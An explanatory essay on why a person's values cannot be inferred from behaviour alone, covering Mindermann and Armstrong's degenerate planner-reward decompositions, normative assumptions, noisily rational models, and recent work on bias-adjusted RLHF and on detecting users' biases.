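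| Prior odds between the endorsed pair and one degenerate pair | about 10^15 to 1 for the endorsed pair | about 10^60,191 to 1 against it |

Proposition 7 holds in both columns if c is at least 50, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in. The extra 200,000 bits would fill only about ten pages of text, and they could record the answers to 200,000 independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake. Even that many answers might not be enough, because an endorsed pair has to cover every situation a person could ever face. But a few general principles might settle most of the questions at once, and the markings would then take far fewer bits.

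Under these weights, "comparable complexity" doesn't mean equal probability. If the mirror image (−p, −R) is ten bits longer than (p, R), the original is about a thousand times as probable (2^10 = 1,024), even if both programs are about a million bits long. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its opposite. This goes further than their proof, which allows a gap of up to c bits.

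Those ten bits are unreliable, though. Code that picks the lowest number is usually as long as code that picks the highest, and a table of rewards takes up the same space with all its signs reversed. Control engineers often write goals as costs to minimise. The mirror image might therefore be as short as the original, or even slightly shorter, depending on details of the language that have nothing to do with the person.

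The number of rivals also matters. If each rival is 20 bits longer than the endorsed pair, a thousand rivals together have about a thousandth of the pair's weight, and a million together have nearly as much weight as the pair.

### Whether preferences are facts about a person

The LessWrong user Veedrac accepts that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple, but objects that they are only descriptions. Veedrac thinks nobody has shown that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a physical person who competently seeks a good outcome from one who seeks a bad outcome so incompetently that the good one results.

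Veedrac compares this to a mountain and its height map. On paper, a program that goes downhill is about as simple as one that goes uphill on a map with the heights reversed. But a ball rolls down a real mountain without any machinery, and building something that climbs an upside-down copy would be much harder. Suffering and happiness are different kinds of experience, so Veedrac wouldn't be surprised to find a similar asymmetry in brains.

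Armstrong replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this agent has preferences R" is a *stance*, an interpretation that somebody adopts for a purpose, rather than a fact about the world. He compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a program playing Go, but for planets it is better to think about matter and physical laws.

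Dennett's stance is meant for predicting people, while Armstrong's is meant for finding out what they want so that someone can help them get it. An interpretation can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Armstrong thinks we confuse the two because evolution gave us an "empathy machine" that serves both, so guessing what other people want also makes us better at predicting them. This makes the machine's interpretations seem simple and natural, but they are simple only for a mind that already has it. "Thor is angry" similarly feels like a simple explanation of lightning, but it is far more complex than electromagnetism. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational without being wrong.

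Veedrac is unconvinced, and compares a reward function to a temperature scale. A scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither choice is much simpler. Anders Celsius originally put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100. Someone who maximised the number without knowing which way the scale ran might freeze everything, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac thinks a person likewise really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, however many reward functions fit their behaviour. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, but thinks it is enough that we can define our preferences, to some extent, through empathy and reflection.

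After a later talk by Armstrong, the AI researcher Daniel Filan asked whether preferences should mean something richer than whatever in the head affects decisions. Armstrong agreed. In the talk he had drawn an agent as a diagram in which knowledge and preferences combine to produce actions. He pointed out that if someone erased the labels, we could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram would fit just as well. Assuming this structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but in his view not nearly enough.

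Armstrong and Veedrac mean partly different things by "preference". If a preference is only the R in a decomposition, then Armstrong is right that behaviour and simplicity leave the choice of R open. If it is also something a person feels, there may well be a fact about which end of the scale is good, as Veedrac believes, but the policy doesn't contain that fact. We can work out the direction of an unlabelled thermometer if we already know that boiling water is hotter than ice. To do the same for a person, we would need to already know that some particular state is suffering.

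## What normative assumptions are and how they are chosen

People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Most of us can tell that a friend is angry or that drink has impaired a stranger's judgement. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. People who agree in these judgements must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*.

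### How they differ from ordinary guesses

A normative assumption favours one decomposition over another although both predict the same behaviour. Bayes' rule shows how it differs from an ordinary prior. For two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′),

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | p, R) ÷ P(evidence | p′, R′).

Suppose someone gives odds of 9 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than weighted to land heads three times in four. After ten heads in a row, the odds are about 6 to 1 against the fair coin, so the data have corrected a bad guess. But if two pairs produce the same policy, any behavior is equally probable under both, so the odds never change, however many of the cake eater's dinners the observer watches.

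Data can correct only part of many everyday assumptions. For example, "Smokers who say they want to quit really do want to" suggests that many of them will buy nicotine patches, which a survey could check. It also implies that the smoking is the mistake and the statement is sincere, which purchase records can't establish.

Armstrong goes further in *Figuring out what Alice wants* and argues that normative assumptions are part of the definition of human values, rather than a means of discovering them. One commenter objects that this claim takes a position on whether moral facts exist, but the definition of a normative assumption doesn't depend on whether they do.

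### Three reasons to pay more

In anchoring experiments, such as the one with social security numbers, people offer more for a product after a high but irrelevant number than after a low one. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines two variants. In one, the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and Armstrong would bet that buyers pay more after a compliment. In the other, the buyer also knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The table gives two readings of each case, along with Armstrong's verdict.

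| What changes the offer | Reading as a value | Reading as a mistake | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant number | The buyer likes paying prices close to numbers they have just heard | The number distorts the buyer's estimate | Bias |
| A compliment or insult | The buyer wants to reward politeness | The buyer's mood distorts the estimate | Somewhere in between |
| The same, in front of the world | The buyer doesn't want people to see them reward an insult | The audience flusters the buyer | Perfectly rational |

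Both readings fit the offers in every row, but Armstrong has yet to hear anyone defend the first reading of the first row. People rule it out because they share the judgement that random numbers are irrelevant to what someone wants, while emotions are relevant and public emotions very relevant.

Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks he is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. Even the rule that preferences should be transitive can't show that anyone is irrational until someone decides which situations count as the same.

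Armstrong thinks these decisions come from the stories people tell about themselves, which contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small, separate tastes. A liking for prices near numbers they have recently encountered doesn't fit such a story, so we treat it as a quirk or an error.

The public case is harder to interpret because an audience changes what happens afterwards. A buyer who pays a rude seller generously may attract more rude sellers, so even someone who cared only about money might refuse. The private insult is more revealing, and people are likely to disagree about it. A Stoic might say that an insult has no bearing on what a box of chocolates is worth. Armstrong admits that different people and cultures would resolve such cases very differently.

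A commenter under the post extends the point to money pumps, which many people regard as clear proof of irrationality. The commenter notes that an agent who enjoys the trades may be getting what they pay for. Manheim's candy bar shopper, for example, might like trading. Conversely, someone who didn't know that people enjoy films might think cinemas were pumping money out of their customers, who pay again and again and leave with nothing. To call the shopper irrational, we need an account of what sorts of things people care about, and the commenter agrees with Armstrong that behaviour alone can't supply one.

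### Trusting people's regrets

One candidate assumption is that people's feelings of regret are accurate. Someone who says "Why didn't I stop to think?" is criticizing their own decision, which suggests both what they wanted and where their planning failed.

Armstrong gives the example of someone who is equally likely to receive a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we trust what they say, they value the sword more. But this doesn't establish that they are rational, because they might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they tell the truth.

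Armstrong then lets the person influence which gift arrives. If they try to get the sword and then say they are pleased with it, one competent planner explains both actions. The explanation that they are a failed liar now requires a planner that is good at obtaining gifts but hopeless at speaking, which is more complicated. After many variations of the experiment, a preference for simplicity strongly favours the competent planner. Occam's razor can't choose between the decompositions on its own, but it helps once we trust the person's regrets.

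The main objection is that regret is only sometimes accurate. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and one commenter imagines a disorder that makes someone regret every choice. If we list all the exceptions, the assumption becomes complicated and a real value becomes hard to tell from an elaborate bias. Armstrong also warns that an AI relying on regret alone might minimise regret, which it could do by making people easier to satisfy.

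### Asking people

Armstrong objects to the idea of asking people what they value and training a system to discount their lies. Someone would have to label which answers are honest, and he argues that this means asking people again, this time about whether the answers are honest. If we can't trust "I am not racist", we can't trust the same speaker's assurance that the statement was true. If other people do the labelling, their biases determine whose statements count.

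People's reports about their own values are also unstable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that answers change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Armstrong would first choose the emotions and stories that seem important and train an AI to recognise them. The AI would then use these categories to interpret many human answers. He accepts that this still consists of humans answering questions, but he expects it to be more stable than letting the AI form its own categories. The expectation is reasonable, but he reports no experiment that tests it. The method also gives whoever chooses the categories a lot of influence.

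In the thread under Kokotajlo's reply, a commenter argues that what people say already rules out the degenerate pairs. For example, people say that a more rational version of themselves would have exercised instead of watching television, and they insist that their reward functions aren't empty. The commenter thinks a decomposition should agree with such statements. Armstrong replies that a statement is an act, and that we need an assumption before we can treat it as evidence about the speaker's values.

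Armstrong is right about the logic, because what people say is part of their policy, and every compatible planner-reward pair reproduces that policy. But the commenter has shown how little we may need to assume. If people's statements about their values are true more often than not, those statements are already strong evidence against the idea that a person wants nothing at all. This assumption doesn't settle which statements to believe when they conflict.

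### Looking inside Alice

We could also look for values in the process that produces behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently.

Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. But suppose we can read her algorithm, and it is one of these:

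- **Money:** estimate the chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above one half.
- **Love:** estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and call if it is below one half.

The code settles the matter only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose we keep the calculation in the second algorithm the same but interpret its "chance of winning" as Bob's chance. Alice then calls when she expects Bob to lose, so she wants the money and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff.

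Human brains don't come with named variables. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggests that brain scans could partly make up for this by showing how the brain handles particular concepts. In *Learning human preferences*, he discusses the remaining difficulty, distinguishing between knowing an agent's behaviour, knowing its internal workings, and knowing what each part of those workings *means*. Someone could label almost the whole mechanism "action selector" and reduce beliefs and preferences to thin channels leading into it. This labelling is nearly the planner that ignores its reward function, and it is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where the parts begin and end.

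Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This helps but is only a rough guide, since a religious belief can outlast many tastes. A commenter asks what happens if no part of the agent corresponds to its preferences because observers calculate them from many parts. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, which fits his view of them as a stance.

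Another commenter defends the usual labels with the example of a hockey match. The teams switch ends for the second period, and an observer who separates a team's goal from its methods can describe the change very briefly. This is a good reason to think the distinction is useful to more than human minds. But the observer can't tell from the switch whether a team wants to score or to avoid scoring, because a team that hated scoring and always failed to avoid it would switch ends in the same way.

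### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the task "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Since people already interpret each other in similar ways, he proposes extracting the assumptions they use. A commenter objects that this is no easier than extracting their preferences, because a person's way of judging others also has many possible decompositions. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier but doesn't think it is impossible. One practical advantage would be that a method learned from some people could be used on others, whereas we can infer little about one person's values from another's.

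Armstrong tries to specify the assumptions mainly in his 2019 research agenda on turning a person's preferences into a utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI would do most of the inferring, but people would have to build in the right assumptions and definitions. The agenda starts with people's mental models of real or imagined situations, in which they label some outcomes as better than others. Armstrong treats these labels as partial preferences and combines them, giving some more weight than others. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI should count happiness and respect as the preferences and steer them away from the relationship.

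Applying this definition still requires a way to find the labels. The commenter who doubted that the assumptions would be easier to extract points out a difficulty. When I imagine you, my brain may contain a model of *your* preferences, and an AI mustn't mistake those for mine. They also expect most neuroscientists to say they couldn't identify people's models within ten years. Armstrong concedes that his appeal to neuroscience is close to science fiction for now.

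### The noisily rational human

Machine learning researchers usually make a much simpler assumption. In the *Boltzmann* or *noisily rational* model, the probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over all available actions a′.

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a and choose well afterwards, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions. If cake is worth 1 more than salad, they choose cake half the time when β = 0, 73% of the time when β = 1, and 95% of the time when β = 3.

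The model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. Researchers usually also assume that β is the same in every situation. The model treats any error that a person makes most of the time as a preference. For example, suppose the cake eater values health but eats cake on 95 nights out of 100. A researcher who sets β = 3 will conclude that cake is worth about 1 more than salad, and more data will only make the researcher more confident.

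Experimenters can test part of this. If someone chooses film A over film B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the model implies they will choose A over C nine times in ten. But no such experiment can show that β is positive. For a single choice, βQ equals (−β)(−Q), so a fairly reliable person who likes cake and a fairly perverse one who likes salad choose cake equally often. Researchers who require β to be positive are making a normative assumption.

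In 2019, Shah and colleagues explored learning people's biases instead of assuming them. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a method of this kind, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Researchers can also train a planner on tasks where they know the reward. The first method has to assume that people are nearly rational, and the second that they want what the experimenter has told them to want.

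### Giving biased answers less weight

Developers of chatbots often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual method applies the Boltzmann model to each pair with a fixed β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each comparison its own value:

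β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)).

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Horter and colleagues judge the chosen answer rather than the question, so an answer that avoids a common bias still counts fully.

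Their larger dataset has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each case, they paired the correct answer with a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these preferences and measured how often it answered new questions correctly.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
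| Biased feedback, fixed β = 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased feedback, adjusted β | 67.6% |

The fixed-β result is so low because the reward model learns which answer usually wins, and further training makes the chatbot give that answer almost every time. For a single pair, the correct answer wins only if its labels have more than three times the weight of the biased ones. When the simulated annotators chose the biased answer five times out of six, adjusting β still gave 53.5%. On a second dataset, the test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

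The gains depended on how accurately the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types on which it was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four on which it was below 55%, the share rose by at most one point. The judge's scores were systematically backwards on some types, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per type to determine which end of the scale indicated bias and reversed the scores where needed.

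Horter and colleagues assume that annotators have underlying preferences and that a biased answer misrepresents them. That is easy to accept for this dataset, because most people who answer a question want to get it right. Whether real annotators make errors in the simulated pattern is an empirical question that researchers could study by collecting real comparisons. The method is harder to justify where there is no correct answer, for instance when someone prefers a smaller pleasure now to a larger one later. Researchers could explain the supposed bias to people and see whether they change their minds, but the researchers would then be assuming that the later opinion is the better guide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people less rational, but those experiments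 also needed a standard of rationality.

### Testing a user for bias

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI can detect a user's bias by watching what the user does. The user repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. On each turn, the user imagines a plausible payout rate for each machine, based on past experience, and plays the machine with the highest. The AI sees these choices but not the results.

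Suppose the user always recognises a win but mistakes 40% of losses for wins. A machine that really pays half the time then seems to pay 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose machine pays 70% of the time behaves exactly the same way, so nobody can use their choices to tell the two users apart. In simulations, even the best possible method guessed correctly only half the time.

The paper then considers confirmation bias, in which users overlook more losses when they expect a machine to pay. The AI can intervene by making the machine produce losses. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps playing. In one simulation, 16 forced losses distinguished the two about 95% of the time. When the users were free to switch machines, it took 27 rounds. But the simulated bias was extreme, since the biased user at first noticed only about one loss in 3,600. Intervention fails for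 some fixed biases, including one where the user misses some wins but recognises every loss.

This problem is milder than the one Mindermann and Armstrong describe, because their observer knows the environment. If the AI knew the true payout rates, it could detect the user who mistakes losses for wins. Biechy and colleagues also assume that users want payouts and choose machines in a particular way. Experiments with real people could test the assumption about how users choose, but the paper reports none. The assumption that users want payouts is partly normative. Someone who keeps playing after 16 losses might be fond of the machine, and forcing more losses wouldn't show whether that fondness was a value or a mistake. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures too disruptive for real use, and would prohibit AI systems from fabricating outcomes.

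### People who are still learning what they like

Some choices that look like mistakes are experiments. A viewer may try several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best, and a recommendation system that treated every early choice as a preference would misjudge them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone whose choices improve over time.

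They first assume only that the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option but can't reliably work out what the others are worth. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may behave the same whether comedies are almost as good or far worse. Under the stronger assumption that the learner is noisily rational and that their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, an observer who has fixed β and the sum of the rewards can recover the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option.

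In the simplest version of the first case, the observer gives all the value to whatever the learner did last. This is close to R_π, the degenerate reward function that values whatever the person does. The method works here because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner ends up doing what is best by the learner's own values. Researchers can check whether a viewer's choices settle down, but a gambler's choices may settle down too, and the gambler might still call the habit a mistake.
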